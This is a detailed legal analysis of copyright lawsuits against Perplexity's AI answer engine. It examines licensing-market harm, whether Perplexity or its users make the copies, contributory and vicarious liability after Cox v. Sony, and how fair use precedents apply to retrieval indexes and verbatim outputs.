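The fourth fair use factor is harm to the market, and a publisher can claim a lost licence fee as harm from any unlicensed use. But fair use requires no licence, so counting the fee as harm seems to assume that the use was not fair, which is what the court has to decide. Lawyers call this the circularity problem.

In *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994), the Second Circuit dealt with the problem by counting only fees from markets that are "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed". Dow Jones and NYP Holdings argue along these lines that their AI agreements establish a market and that Perplexity knew about it. OpenAI signed its agreement before any of the 2025 rulings on AI summaries, so the publishers did not invent the fee for this lawsuit.

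That is a good answer to the claim that the market is imaginary, but it does not show what OpenAI and Meta were paying for. An AI company might want dependable access to paywalled articles and archives even if copying them were fair use. According to Axios, News Corp also agreed to share "journalistic expertise" with OpenAI. Some of the money may also be for avoiding a lawsuit. News Corp's chief executive, Robert Thomson, called its approach "a woo and a sue strategy", with "a discount for those who hand themselves in" and a penalty for those who resist. A price negotiated on that basis partly reflects what both sides think a court might do, so the argument is still partly circular.

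The contracts could clear up much of this, especially if they set a separate price for using current articles in answers. Evidence that an existing customer had asked for a discount because Perplexity paid nothing would help the publishers even more, since they could document that loss, but nothing public suggests that this happened. Sixteen months after the publishers sued Perplexity, Meta agreed to pay up to about as much per year as OpenAI. Perplexity could argue that the licensing market is thriving despite its product, and the publishers could reply that this is because they sue companies that don't pay.

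If people stop visiting the *Post*'s website because Perplexity has given them the paper's own sentences, the *Post* loses advertising revenue whether or not the law required a licence. So far, the publishers have very little evidence of such losses. Their best evidence is of lost licence fees, which are easier to dispute in law.

### Perplexity's payments to publishers

Perplexity said it created its 2024 Publishers' Program to "further support the vital work of media organizations", and that it needed to ensure publishers could "thrive as Perplexity grows". It promised to share advertising revenue, but had not yet begun to host the advertisements when it announced the programme. Dow Jones and NYP Holdings called the programme an attempt to dictate licence terms to publishers whose work Perplexity had already taken.

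In August 2025 Perplexity announced a more generous formula for its Comet Plus news bundle. AdExchanger reported that the company planned to give publishers 80 per cent of the subscription revenue when their content was used in AI search answers. A publisher's income would depend on how many people subscribe. Perplexity would need $62.5 million in annual subscription revenue to pay all participating publishers a combined $50 million a year, which is the most that Meta will pay News Corp alone. Dow Jones declined to tell AdExchanger whether the offer would affect its lawsuit. Stinchcomb said more generally that "we need to be properly paid" for any use.

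Perplexity presents these schemes as support for journalism. The schemes also let it argue that publishers can earn money from its answers, and that those who don't join have chosen to forgo that money. The publishers see its payments to some newspapers for material in its answers as a concession that such material has a price, and they quote Yarats's remark about having to work with content creators as further proof.

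The publishers have the better argument on whether a licensing market exists, because Perplexity is a buyer in it. Its payments do not prove that the law requires them, since companies also pay suppliers to secure their cooperation or avoid a dispute. Money paid to other publishers does not replace what the *Journal* and the *Post* may have lost. The schemes do help Perplexity on price, however, because they suggest a fee tied to its fairly modest revenue instead of a fixed sum on the scale of Meta's.

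CNN's abandoned partnership with Perplexity may be the closest comparison available. Its terms are not public, but they could show what Perplexity was willing to give a large news organisation for the use of its reporting.

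## Whether Perplexity or its user is responsible for an answer

The screenshot of the Mets column shows that Perplexity's product put out a copy of a *Post* article, but a copyright owner also has to show who made the copy. A user typed the request, and Perplexity's software wrote out the column. In four other lawsuits, Perplexity argues that the user did the copying. If courts agree, Perplexity could defeat the output claim without proving that reproducing an article is fair use.

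A company can be liable for copyright infringement in three ways. It infringes directly if it makes the copy itself, whether or not it knew that the material was protected. It is liable for contributory infringement if it deliberately promotes someone else's infringement or provides the means for it. It is vicariously liable if it profits directly from infringement that it has the right and ability to control, as a dance hall owner may do when a hired band plays unlicensed songs. Lawyers call contributory and vicarious liability "secondary" because both require somebody else to have infringed.

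### The other suits against Perplexity

Perplexity has made this argument against four groups of plaintiffs who sued after Dow Jones and NYP Holdings, all in the same Manhattan court.

| Plaintiffs | Suit filed | Judge | Current motion against the output claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopaedia Britannica and Merriam-Webster | 10 September 2025 | Jennifer Rochon | 3 November 2025 |
| *Chicago Tribune* | 4 December 2025 | Loretta Preska | 17 April 2026 |
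| *New York Times*, later joined by its subsidiaries Wirecutter and The Athletic | 5 December 2025 | Loretta Preska | 17 April 2026 |
| CNN | May 2026 | Loretta Preska | 21 August 2026 |

Law360's *Encyclopaedia Britannica, Inc. et al v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2025) and *NYT, Chicago Tribune Sue Perplexity Over 'Verbatim' Outputs* (2025) give the filing dates and judges for the first three suits. By early December 2026, no ruling on any of these motions had become public, although Britannica's had been pending for more than a year. The April motion was Perplexity's second against the two newspapers, which had amended their complaints in March instead of opposing the first.

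Both newspaper suits are now before Preska after Judge Failla declined to treat them as related to the Dow Jones case. The Manhattan court's rules do not make civil cases related merely because they share a party or a legal question, which may explain her decision. The Dow Jones case was also more than a year old by then.

Three Japanese newspapers are suing Perplexity in Tokyo. The *Yomiuri Shimbun* sued in early August 2025, and the *Asahi Shimbun* and Nikkei followed later that month. Nikkei is short for Nihon Keizai Shimbun, which won the *Comline* case. The court will apply Japanese law on who is responsible for a copy.

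### The cable company's video recorder

Under the volitional conduct rule, a party is a direct infringer only if its own conduct caused the copying. The name is a little misleading because the rule has never required an intention to infringe, as Garhart (2026) points out in *Is Perplexity’s ‘no volition’ copyright strategy a clever legal shield*.

The leading case in the Second Circuit is *Cartoon Network v. CSC Holdings* (2008), usually called *Cablevision* after the cable company. Cablevision planned a video recording service that would store customers' recordings on the company's computers instead of in a box under the television. When a customer chose a programme, the system would record it for that customer to play back later. Owners of the programmes sued Cablevision for direct infringement.

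The Second Circuit held that Cablevision's customer made the recording. It distinguished asking an employee to copy something, which the employee decides to do, from giving a command to a machine that carries it out automatically. Cablevision chose which channels to offer, but the court thought that choice too remote from the copying. The judges left open whether a company could contribute so much to a copy that it would be directly liable even though someone else made it.

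### Perplexity's argument

Perplexity's *Consolidated Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendant’s Motions to Dismiss* (2026), filed against the *Times* and the *Tribune*, applies *Cablevision* to the answer engine. It argues that the user triggers the answer, since no Perplexity employee acts between the prompt and the response, and that building a machine that responds to prompts is no more volitional than building Cablevision's recorder.

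Perplexity also relies on the wording of the prompts, which included a request for the first five paragraphs of an article, another for "exact passages", and several for the contents of a named article. Perplexity thinks the newspapers or their lawyers probably wrote these prompts. The two complaints describe infringing answers for eleven registered works, six from the *Tribune* and five from the *Times*, while the *Times* alone says Perplexity infringed millions.

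The objection that the prompts were written for litigation is often used to argue that the evidence is unrepresentative, but combined with the volition argument, it would also mean that the example shows no infringement by anyone. If the user makes the copy, and the user was testing the product for the *Tribune*, then the *Tribune* copied its own article, which it is free to do. Perplexity argues similarly on secondary liability that the newspapers identify no third party who infringed. The newspapers would need to find real users who received copied text, and those users would be in Perplexity's logs.

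Preska applied the volition rule in *Lopez v. Bonanza.com* (2019), where she required more than ownership of a platform that other people use to make illegal copies. Perplexity also cites *Lopez* in its defense against CNN, along with *White v. DistroKid* (2025), which concerned a music service. But in those cases users put the disputed material on the service, whereas Perplexity supplies the journalism itself when users ask a question. *Cablevision* is the better precedent for Perplexity because the cable company also provided the material that its customers copied.

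No judge appears to have decided how the volition rule applies to an answer engine. Judge Stein let claims over OpenAI's outputs proceed in December 2025, as Barry Sookman reported, but Perplexity notes that nobody had made the volition argument to him. Cohere challenged the direct infringement claim against it only over summaries, according to Loeb & Loeb.

### The newspapers' reply

The *Times* and the *Tribune* answered on 15 May 2026 that "Perplexity itself scraped, crawled, copied, and curated" their content for use in its answers, as quoted in MLex's *Chicago Tribune, New York Times defend copyright claims against Perplexity AI* (2026). Britannica had similarly argued the previous November that copying inputs and generating outputs are parts of one integrated system, which Perplexity cannot divide into pieces, according to the summary in MLex's *Britannica, Webster defend US copyright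 claims against Perplexity* (2025).

Some of this reply conflicts with *Cablevision*. A cable company also builds its system and decides what to put on it, but the Second Circuit still held the customer responsible for the recording. Perplexity quotes a 2013 decision about a different video recorder, in which a Manhattan judge wrote that initiating the copying matters more than selecting what is available or creating "the technological structure". If the volitional act is crawling the *Times*'s website, it fits most naturally under the input claim, and the newspapers still have to connect it to the copy that appears in an answer.

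The newspapers have a stronger argument about what happens after the user submits a question. Cablevision's system recorded the programme that the customer had selected. Perplexity's software selects the relevant documents and the passages to give the model, and the model determines how much of their wording the answer repeats. Garhart, an intellectual property lawyer not involved in the case, doubts that *Cablevision* extends to a product that generates text as well as storing and transmitting it. He expects Perplexity's argument to fail at the dismissal stage, though he thinks it could still make it harder for the newspapers to win summary judgment.

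The newspapers' lawyer, Steven Lieberman, overstated Perplexity's position when he said in March that the company "does not dispute" copying paywalled *Times* journalism to answer customers. Perplexity had left the input claim out of its motion but had not admitted it, and it states in the April version that it disputes the claim.

A ruling in Reddit's suit gives the newspapers some indirect help. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026), the judge found it plausible that Perplexity had itself bypassed Google's barriers against automated searching, because it set the parameters and "conduct[ed] the actual queries itself". Perplexity presumably ran many of those searches to answer users' questions, yet the judge treated the company as the searcher. However, the ruling concerned the ban on bypassing technical locks, and the judge was distinguishing Perplexity from SerpApi,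 which supplied the scraping tool. The summary does not suggest that anyone blamed the users.

### Two kinds of request

Perplexity's case that the user is responsible is strongest when a user types "give me the full text of this article", because the user has chosen a particular work and asked for a copy of it, much as Cablevision's customer did by choosing a programme.

Even here the comparison is imperfect, because Perplexity's product, unlike a recorder, does not always copy what it is told to. It copied the whole Mets column but only the start of another *Post* article, and it declined to retype two paragraphs of a *Journal* story. Perplexity has guardrails that are supposed to stop some requests, so it has at least tried to decide which copies users can have. A court could see that as control over the copying. Perplexity could fairly reply that the guardrails are automatic too, and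 that a company should not become liable by trying to prevent infringement.

Now suppose the user asks, "what happened at the company today?" The user names no article and may not know that the *Journal* has written one. Perplexity's software finds the *Journal*'s story, ranks it above others and selects passages from it. If the answer repeats three of the *Journal*'s paragraphs, it is hard to see how the user made that copy, since the user only wanted to know what had happened and different wording would have answered the question just as well.

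Perplexity itself cites a decision that points this way, *EMI v. MP3tunes* (2016), in which the Second Circuit found volitional conduct where an online music service's system retrieved copyrighted material that no user had specifically requested. To bring an open-ended question within *Cablevision*, Perplexity would have to treat any question as a request for whatever text the answer contains. It comes close to this in the CNN case, where it argues that the analysis stays the same even if Perplexity selects the source, because Cablevision selected its channels. Cablevision did select the channels, but its customers still picked the programme.

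News publishers are less likely to find a clear copy of their work when a user asks an open question, because the answer may combine several sources and contain little except facts. Perplexity says that CNN does not allege any infringing answers to "more generic prompts". The requests that most reliably produce an article's text are therefore the ones for which Perplexity can most easily blame the user.

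The Mets exchange falls between the two, because Perplexity found the column and the user then chose to have it copied. The publishers would have a stronger example if the logs showed Perplexity answering a stranger's ordinary question in the *Journal*'s own sentences.

### Contributory infringement after *Cox v. Sony*

If the user makes the copy, a publisher can still try to hold Perplexity responsible for helping. The Supreme Court made this much harder in *Cox v. Sony* in March 2026. Sony and other music companies had sued Cox, an internet provider, because its subscribers shared songs illegally over its network. Cox knew that particular subscribers kept infringing and had relaxed its policies for dealing with them, and its internal emails could be read as contemptuous of copyright law.

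The Court held that a service provider is liable for contributory infringement only if it intended people to use its service to infringe, not if it merely knew about infringement and failed to stop it. A plaintiff can prove that intention in two ways. The provider may have induced infringement by actively encouraging it, or it may have sold a service tailored to infringement, meaning one with no substantial lawful use.

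Before *Cox*, courts in the Second Circuit also allowed claims that a company had knowingly and materially contributed to infringement. Stein relied on that theory in April 2025 when he let contributory claims against OpenAI and Microsoft proceed. Perplexity argues that *Cox* now rules it out, and the argument looks right. Justice Sotomayor, who agreed with the result in *Cox* but not the reasoning, objected that the majority had eliminated liability for aiding and abetting. CNN, which sued two months after *Cox*, pleads inducement but not material contribution.

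Under *Cox*, a company can still be contributorily liable if it induces infringement or its service is tailored to infringement, but neither ground fits the newspapers' case well. An answer engine has lawful uses, so it is not tailored to infringement. For inducement, the *Times* and the *Tribune* rely on the slogan "Skip the Links", which they say encourages people to get their news from answers based on copied articles. Perplexity replies that the slogan only means users need not read and combine the sources themselves. Perplexity's argument is stronger, because someone who reads a lawful summary of the facts also skips the link, and the slogan does not encourage anyone to ask for an article's text. By comparison, the file-sharing company in *MGM v. Grokster* (2005) advertised itself as "the best Napster alternative" after record companies had successfully sued Napster.

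Judge McMahon let contributory infringement claims against Cohere proceed in November 2025, partly because of how Cohere had advertised access to news. Her decision came before *Cox*, and Perplexity says it disagrees with her if she meant that promoting news content is always inducement. Perplexity also says that, unlike Cohere, it has a programme for paying publishers. This distinction is weak because paying some publishers does not show what Perplexity encouraged users to do with other publishers' articles.

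*Cox* also makes the volition argument more valuable to Perplexity. Garhart, describing the law before *Cox*, wrote that Perplexity could win on volition and still face secondary liability. If Perplexity now won on both volition and contributory liability, it could know that users were extracting whole articles, do little about it and owe the newspapers nothing for those answers, unless they proved vicarious liability. The newspapers could sue individual users, but that would hardly be worth the expense. A judge who dislikes that result has a reason to read *Cablevision* narrowly, although the Supreme Court accepted a similar result for internet providers.

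### Vicarious liability

In its motions, Perplexity does not contest that it has the right and ability to supervise what its product gives users, but it argues that it has no direct financial interest in any infringement. A subscriber pays the same monthly fee whether the answers contain recipes or copied articles. In 2024, a federal appeals court accepted this reasoning for Cox's monthly internet fees, and the Supreme Court declined to review that part of the case.

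The argument is less convincing for Perplexity's Sonar API, which lets other companies' software send it questions. Perplexity acknowledges that API customers pay per answer, but says the price depends on the number and complexity of the questions, not on whether an answer contains protected text. Even so, a payment for one answer that reproduces an article is more directly tied to the copying than a monthly subscription is. Many of the *Times* and *Tribune*'s verbatim examples came from this API.

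A plaintiff can also prove a financial interest by showing that the chance to infringe attracts customers. The *Times* and the *Tribune* allege that high-quality news encourages people to subscribe, but subscribers may only want good summaries. Evidence that many paying users ask for articles they cannot otherwise open would be more persuasive.

### The input claim and the Dow Jones case

Perplexity does not use the volition argument against the input claims in any of its motions. It instead describes the input claim as one about its "own—i.e., volitional—acts". That seems unavoidable for articles it copied in advance, because when a crawler saves a *Journal* story to an index, no user has asked for it and perhaps none ever will.

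Responsibility is less clear for pages fetched on demand. Perplexity could argue that a user's question triggered the copying, much as it told Cloudflare that such visits were not crawling. It could argue the same about the copy in the model's context window, which Dow Jones and NYP Holdings' output claim appears to cover. But a user who asks about a company does not request either copy and usually does not know that it exists, so *MP3tunes* is an obstacle to this argument too.

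Perplexity did not raise volition in its motion to dismiss the Dow Jones case, which concerned the choice of court and the ten later works. Published accounts of its answer to the complaint quote its fair use defence but do not show whether it also pleads that users are responsible. It may not need to plead this, because a plaintiff must prove volitional conduct to establish direct infringement. Perplexity can probably contest that element at summary judgment even if its answer simply denied making the copies. Its earlier objections to the publishers' test queries could support that argument.

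The argument that users make the copies in Perplexity's answers could hurt the plaintiffs more in this case than in the others. Dow Jones and NYP Holdings bring no separate count for contributory or vicarious infringement, so *Cox* does not directly weaken their claims, but they also have no such count to fall back on if Failla accepts the argument. They would still have the input claim and the trademark count. Failla could also consult the source code and logs, while Rochon and Preska, whose rulings would not bind her, must decide the pending motions on the complaints alone.

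## Whether fair use covers the copying

Perplexity wins both copyright counts if it proves fair use, even if the publishers prove all the copying they allege. Its best argument is that its index is one more search database. Because a search engine has to copy pages to make them searchable, judges have let search companies copy whole works without permission. In a court filing that Bloomberg Law quotes, Perplexity wrote that the law "has always allowed providers of search technology to index the web". On this view, most of its answers pass on facts that nobody owns, and the index would still be lawful even if an answer wrongly repeated an article's paragraphs.

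Dow Jones and NYP Holdings accept that ordinary search engines also copy a vast amount. They write that copyright owners have historically tolerated this copying because a list of links sends readers to the source, where their visits earn money. They object that Perplexity uses similar copies to write something people read instead of the original. They also quote the company's promise to deliver "the equal in human labor of a journalist" in seconds. If Perplexity copies articles to do a newspaper's work, its purpose is much the same as the newspaper's, which counts against it on the first factor and probably on the fourth.

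Of the main decisions on which the two sides can draw, only those of the Supreme Court and the Second Circuit bind Judge Failla.

| Decision | Court | Binds Failla? | What users saw of the copied work | Fair use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Authors Guild v. Google* (2015) | Second Circuit | Yes | Up to three short snippets per search | Yes |
| *Fox News v. TVEyes* (2018) | Second Circuit | Yes | Video clips of up to ten minutes | No |
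| *Warhol v. Goldsmith* (2023) | Supreme Court | Yes | A silkscreen portrait based on a photograph | Only the first factor decided, against fair use |
| *Associated Press v. Meltwater* (2013) | Manhattan trial court | No | Headline, opening words and another short excerpt | No |
| *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025) | California federal trial court | No | Nothing that the authors complained of | Yes for training, no for keeping pirated copies |
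| *Kadrey v. Meta* (2025) | California federal trial court | No | At most about 50 words of any book | Yes, on the evidence in that case |
| *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* (2026) | Third Circuit | No | Nothing | No |

Defendants who showed their users little of the copied work have mostly won. *Ross* is the main exception, so it is unusually important to the input claim.

### Book snippets, news clippings and television clips

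Google had scanned more than 20 million library books without asking their authors. Its search tool showed users which books contained a word and how often, along with up to three snippets, each usually an eighth of a page. Google permanently withheld one snippet on every page and one page in every ten, so that nobody could piece a book together. The Second Circuit held that the scanning and the snippets were both fair use, because Google gave people information about the books without giving them a usable substitute.

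The passage most helpful to Perplexity concerns a student who wants to know the year in which Franklin Roosevelt caught polio. A snippet from a biography supplies the year, and the student never buys or borrows the book. The court said that such a lost sale generally doesn't count as harm, because the biographer does not own the date. It added that Google would even have been entitled to take the date from the book and answer the student itself. Perplexity's product routinely answers questions this way, although a full answer about a news story conveys much more than a date.

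The same judges warned that the case "tests the boundaries of fair use". They also rejected the idea that anyone may freely copy and redistribute news reports because they are factual. A year earlier, in *Authors Guild v. HathiTrust* (2014), the Second Circuit had approved a full-text search database of library books that showed users only the page numbers where a word appeared.

The facts of *Meltwater* are closer to Perplexity's. Meltwater sold a news-monitoring service to businesses. Its crawlers indexed news sites, and when a story contained a customer's keyword, the customer received the headline, a link, the story's opening words and some text around the keyword. These excerpts reproduced between 4.5 and 61 per cent of the Associated Press articles at issue. Judge Denise Cote rejected Meltwater's fair use defence. She thought it was a paid clipping service that used a search engine's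 methods, rather than the search engine it claimed to be. One of her reasons for rejecting the defence was that customers clicked through to the articles only about 0.08 per cent of the time. Even the lowest TollBit figure for AI tools is more than three times as high, though still well below 1 per cent.

Cote decided *Meltwater* two years before the Google ruling, and the parties settled before an appeals court could review it. Meltwater's service also always sent out the Associated Press's own words, whereas Perplexity usually rewrites what it finds. Her decision is therefore good authority against an answer that copies an article's opening, but weaker against one that reports its facts.

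The Second Circuit's decision in *TVEyes* carries more weight. TVEyes recorded more than 1,400 television and radio channels around the clock and made the recordings searchable by their captions. Subscribers paid $500 a month to search for a word and watch the clips in which someone had said it. The court accepted that the service was somewhat transformative, since it let people find the few minutes they wanted among thousands of hours. But it held that supplying the clips was not fair use, because subscribers could see virtually all the Fox content they needed without Fox being paid. The judges treated TVEyes's commercial success as evidence that people would pay for such access.

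Fox did not challenge the searchable database on appeal, so the court ruled only against the delivery of the clips. Perplexity can cite that outcome as a model for this case, although the court did not hold that the database was fair use.

### How broadly to describe the purpose

In *Warhol v. Goldsmith*, Andy Warhol had based a series of silkscreens on Lynn Goldsmith's photograph of the musician Prince. In 2016 the Warhol foundation licensed one of them to a magazine publisher for an issue about Prince, and photographers license their pictures for the same kind of use. The Supreme Court held that in that use the silkscreen and the photograph shared substantially the same purpose. Any new meaning Warhol had added was not enough to win the first fair use factor for the foundation.

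A judge now has to identify the specific use, decide how far its purpose differs from the original's, and weigh that difference against the commercial nature of the use. If the purposes are much the same and the use is commercial, the copier needs some other justification. The publishers follow this test closely in their complaint, where they say that the answer engine "adds no new expression, meaning, or message of its own".

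That claim is too strong, because an answer that compares five newspapers' accounts of a merger contains something none of them wrote. But after *Warhol*, adding something new helps Perplexity's fair use defense less than it once would have. A judge could say broadly that the *Journal* and Perplexity both tell people what happened, or more narrowly that a newspaper reports events while Perplexity finds and combines reports to answer a particular question. Both descriptions are reasonable, and neither *Warhol* nor the Google decision settles which one a judge should use for an answer engine.

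### What the AI rulings leave open

In *Bartz*, Judge William Alsup considered each of Anthropic's uses of books separately. Anthropic had bought and scanned some books and downloaded millions of others from pirate sites. Alsup found that training on legally acquired books was fair use but did not extend this to the pirated material, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Federal Courts Issue First Key Rulings on Fair Use Defense*. The plaintiffs did not claim that Anthropic's model reproduced their books for users.

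Alsup therefore had no reason to consider a system that looks up an article and writes from it, but each side can use his reasoning by analogy. Perplexity can argue that copying whole works inside a company's systems may be fair if the public never sees the copies. The publishers can argue that a stored library needs its own justification, separate from whatever the company later does with it. They say Perplexity obtained paywalled stories without permission, though they do not accuse it of using pirate libraries. If the source code showed a crawler evading a paywall, *Bartz* would help them more.

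In *Kadrey*, decided two days later, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the thirteen authors suing it had produced too little evidence of harm. But he thought that training on copyrighted books without permission would often be unlawful. He was concerned about market dilution, in which a model trained on books floods the market with competing books that do not copy any particular one. PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* reports that news publishers quote him as suggesting that news may be especially vulnerable to this.

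Dow Jones and NYP Holdings don't need such a contested theory. They complain that an answer drawn from that morning's story replaces the story itself. This is more direct competition than the kind that worried Chhabria, and it is easier to test. But his ruling suggests they will still need evidence, because the authors in that case lost even though he sympathised with their argument.

*Ross* is the only one of the three from an appeals court. ROSS Intelligence built a legal search engine that answered plain-language questions with passages from about ten million judicial opinions, which nobody owns. To train it, contractors wrote about 25,000 memos containing legal questions, many of them based on headnotes from Thomson Reuters' Westlaw service. Headnotes are short summaries of legal points written by Westlaw's editors. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*,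 Montgomery-Reeves (2026) wrote for the Third Circuit that this was "no more than an ordinary copyright case", and that the use was not fair because ROSS had used the headnotes for a highly similar purpose and aspired to compete directly with their owner.

Users of ROSS never saw a headnote, so the publishers can cite the decision to argue that internal copying may be unfair even when the product shows none of the copied text. In the trial ruling, Judge Stephanos Bibas had found that the first and fourth factors favoured Thomson Reuters and outweighed the other two. Jenner & Block's *Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training Is Not Fair Use* highlights his willingness to consider ROSS's plans for the whole product and not just the immediate purpose of the copying. If Failla does the same, Perplexity can't defend its index simply by saying that it is for searching.

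The comparison with ROSS has limits, however. ROSS copied the headnotes for training, and the text it retrieved was in the public domain. Bibas and Montgomery-Reeves also noted that its AI was not generative. It returned existing passages instead of writing new text, which left less to weigh against the similarity between its purpose and that of Thomson Reuters. Thomson Reuters could also show that some law firms had switched to ROSS, whereas Dow Jones and NYP Holdings have not publicly identified a lost subscriber.

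The Third Circuit had reached a different result in April 2026 in *ASTM v. UpCodes*. UpCodes had republished, word for word, technical standards that legislators had adopted into building codes, and the court found that this was likely fair use. Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* explains that the copying served the distinct purpose of telling people what the law is, and that the owner of the standards had failed to prove it lost its market. Newspaper articles do not become law, but the case shows that the court can accept verbatim copying when proof of harm is missing.

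### Two government positions

In May 2025, the US Copyright Office considered retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) separately from training in a pre-publication report on generative AI. It thought RAG was less likely to be transformative when the product summarises or abridges the retrieved works, such as news articles, than when it provides links. The publishers had drawn almost the same distinction in their complaint seven months earlier.

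The report does not bind any court, and the Justice Department has since rejected part of it. On 1 September 2026 the department filed a statement in the combined OpenAI suits, urging Judge Stein to find that training a model on copyrighted works is fair use. Insurance Journal's *US Government Backs OpenAI in New York Times Copyright Case* (2026) reported that the filing appeared to be the government's first intervention in disputes over AI training. Albanese's *U.S. Department of Justice Files Legal Brief* (2026) reported that the department called market dilution "deeply flawed" and said in a footnote that the Copyright Office head's understanding does not "warrant deference". The Trump administration had tried to fire the office's head the year before.

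The Justice Department's support is less useful to Perplexity than to OpenAI, because the department defends copying text to build a model, and adding a *Journal* story to a retrieval index doesn't build one. *DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight* (Sag, 2026) quotes the department's reasoning that training copies text to "build an intelligent, interactive model", a different purpose from educating or entertaining readers.

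The department also wants courts to judge each use separately and to distinguish internal training from public outputs, as Lowenstein Sandler's *US Government Backs Fair Use for AI Training in OpenAI Copyright Litigation* explains. Under that approach, a company cannot defend retrieval with the arguments for training. Perplexity could still use the government's policy argument that compulsory licence fees would favour the largest technology companies, since it is much smaller than they are. Judges can decide how much weight, if any, to give such a statement.

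### The pending motions in the OpenAI litigation

Stein may become the first Manhattan judge to decide whether retrieving news articles for an AI answer is fair use. OpenAI, Microsoft and five groups of news plaintiffs, including the *New York Times*, asked him for summary judgment on 4 September 2026. Most of the argument is about training, but OpenAI also defends Browse, the feature that lets ChatGPT read web pages.

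OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how ChatGPT searches the web to answer a question. ChatGPT turns the question into a search query and sends it to Microsoft's Bing, which returns links and short snippets. ChatGPT then selects the pages that look relevant and requests them. It takes a limited excerpt from each page and writes an answer with links. OpenAI says that users do not see the excerpts, and that the model limits how many words from any one source can appear in its answer.

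OpenAI argues that Browse is a research tool that copies articles only to extract their facts. It relies on the Roosevelt passage in the Google decision and on *Assessment Technologies v. WIREdata* (2003), in which another appeals court said that a company may copy a protected work if that is the only way to get the unprotected data inside it. Perplexity could make nearly all of the same argument.

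The facts differ from those in OpenAI's case in ways that mostly hurt Perplexity. OpenAI says that in more than 96 per cent of the alleged Browse infringements, it received only a search snippet from Bing and never requested the article. Perplexity keeps its own index, which the publishers believe contains the full text of their articles. Whatever limits Perplexity had in 2024 did not stop it from printing an entire *Post* column. But if discovery showed that Perplexity fetches most news pages on demand, takes a few paragraphs and discards them, its product would look much more like OpenAI's description of Browse.

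OpenAI has a second defence that would be harder for Perplexity to use. It says that the publishers knew how to block Browse through robots.txt but waited months to do so, and that this delay amounted to permission until they did. Judge Cote rejected a similar argument in *Meltwater*, although OpenAI says that was because Meltwater offered no expert evidence about how robots.txt works. Perplexity would have to explain how it could infer permission after the publishers' letter of July 2024, or from a site that had tried to block its crawler.

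The news plaintiffs are pressing their own motion on retrieval and outputs against Microsoft only. According to PPC Land, they say those issues are not ready for a decision against OpenAI until Stein rules on a request for sanctions. MLex's *News publishers move for judgment against Microsoft, OpenAI in US copyright case* (2026) reports that they quote Microsoft's own lawyer, who said chatbots, unlike a list of links, are "actually designed to answer your question". The quotation serves the same purpose as the "Skip the Links" slogan in the Perplexity case.

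The plaintiffs also want Stein to give the California rulings little weight. The *Times* told him that *Bartz* and *Kadrey* are different cases and asked him to apply binding precedent, according to Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026).

*Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that Stein accepted 56 briefs from outside groups on 6 November. Wikimedia's brief is especially relevant to Perplexity because it supports neither side. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) explains that Wikimedia thinks training was likely fair use, but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers likely is not. Wikipedia's text is free to reuse under conditions that include giving credit, so Wikimedia has less financial interest in the result than a newspaper does.

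No ruling on the motions had become public by early December 2026. An appeal of Stein's decision could settle the question for Failla if it is decided soon enough.

### The four factors and the input claim

On the first factor, Failla must decide whether to consider the stored copy alone or the whole product. Viewed alone, a searchable copy of the *Journal* resembles Google's scans. Google used its scans both to find books and to display snippets, so a second use of the stored text doesn't automatically make the copying unfair. But Google's snippets gave users information about a book they might then read, while Perplexity's slogan encouraged its users not to visit the source. A judge who considers the whole product has good reason to side with the publishers.

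Perplexity could then argue that the copying was necessary. Bibas rejected that argument from ROSS because ROSS did not need Westlaw's headnotes to build a search tool. Perplexity's argument is stronger when the *Journal* has an exclusive, because the facts may not exist anywhere else and software cannot extract them without copying the story. It is weaker when the Associated Press, a government agency or other websites report the same facts. Even for an exclusive, Perplexity would have to explain why it needed to keep the copy once it had the facts.

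The second factor slightly favours Perplexity because the articles are published and mostly factual. This factor seldom decides a case, and the Second Circuit's remark about news reports limits its weight. It also helps Perplexity less with a sports column, which people read mostly for the writer's opinions and jokes.

On the third factor, copying entire articles does not necessarily count against Perplexity. The Second Circuit allowed Google to copy whole books because a search tool needs all the words, and it gave more weight to how much the public could see. ROSS won this factor in the trial court for the same reason. Perplexity's guardrails therefore matter even to the input claim. Google's limits applied automatically to every user, while Perplexity's system refused some requests for an article's text and granted others. If the logs show that users regularly received full articles, Perplexity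 could lose the benefit of having kept its copies internal.

The fourth factor is the hardest to predict. The publishers say there are established and growing markets for content to use in RAG indexes. In *TVEyes*, the Second Circuit counted the fees that Fox could have earned from a service like the defendant's. But in the Google case, it refused to count fees for supplying information about books, because authors have no exclusive right to sell that information. An index licence can cover both kinds of value, since it lets an AI company find facts and use the publisher's sentences.

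Sag (2026) argues in his own brief to Stein, *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, that licences bought for access or to avoid a lawsuit do not establish a broader market. If News Corp's deals were of this kind, much of the publishers' licensing evidence would not show that such a market exists. But Sag was writing about training, which he thinks would require licensing on an impossible scale. An answer engine can work with far fewer sources than training requires, and Perplexity already pays some of its sources.

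The burden of proof helps the publishers on this factor. Perplexity has to show that its copying did not harm existing or likely markets, so the limited public evidence of lost readers counts partly against Perplexity. A judge may still expect the publishers to answer any evidence from Perplexity's economist, as Chhabria expected of the authors in *Kadrey*. OpenAI's economist has already told Stein that people who adopted ChatGPT did not visit the plaintiffs' websites any less.

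Based on the public record, either side could win the input claim. The Google decision gives Perplexity a serious defence, but the company would have to persuade Failla that a database built for writing answers deserves the same treatment as one built for finding books.

### The four factors and the output claim

Perplexity has very little basis for claiming fair use when an answer reproduces a whole article. Its user received the full Mets column, which served the same purpose on Perplexity as on the *Post*'s website. Anyone who read it on Perplexity had no need to open the original. *TVEyes* and *Meltwater* both weigh against Perplexity. The Google decision does not help it, since the court approved snippets partly because nobody could piece them together into a book. Even OpenAI, while defending retrieval, says an answer substantially similar to an article would need its own infringement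 analysis.

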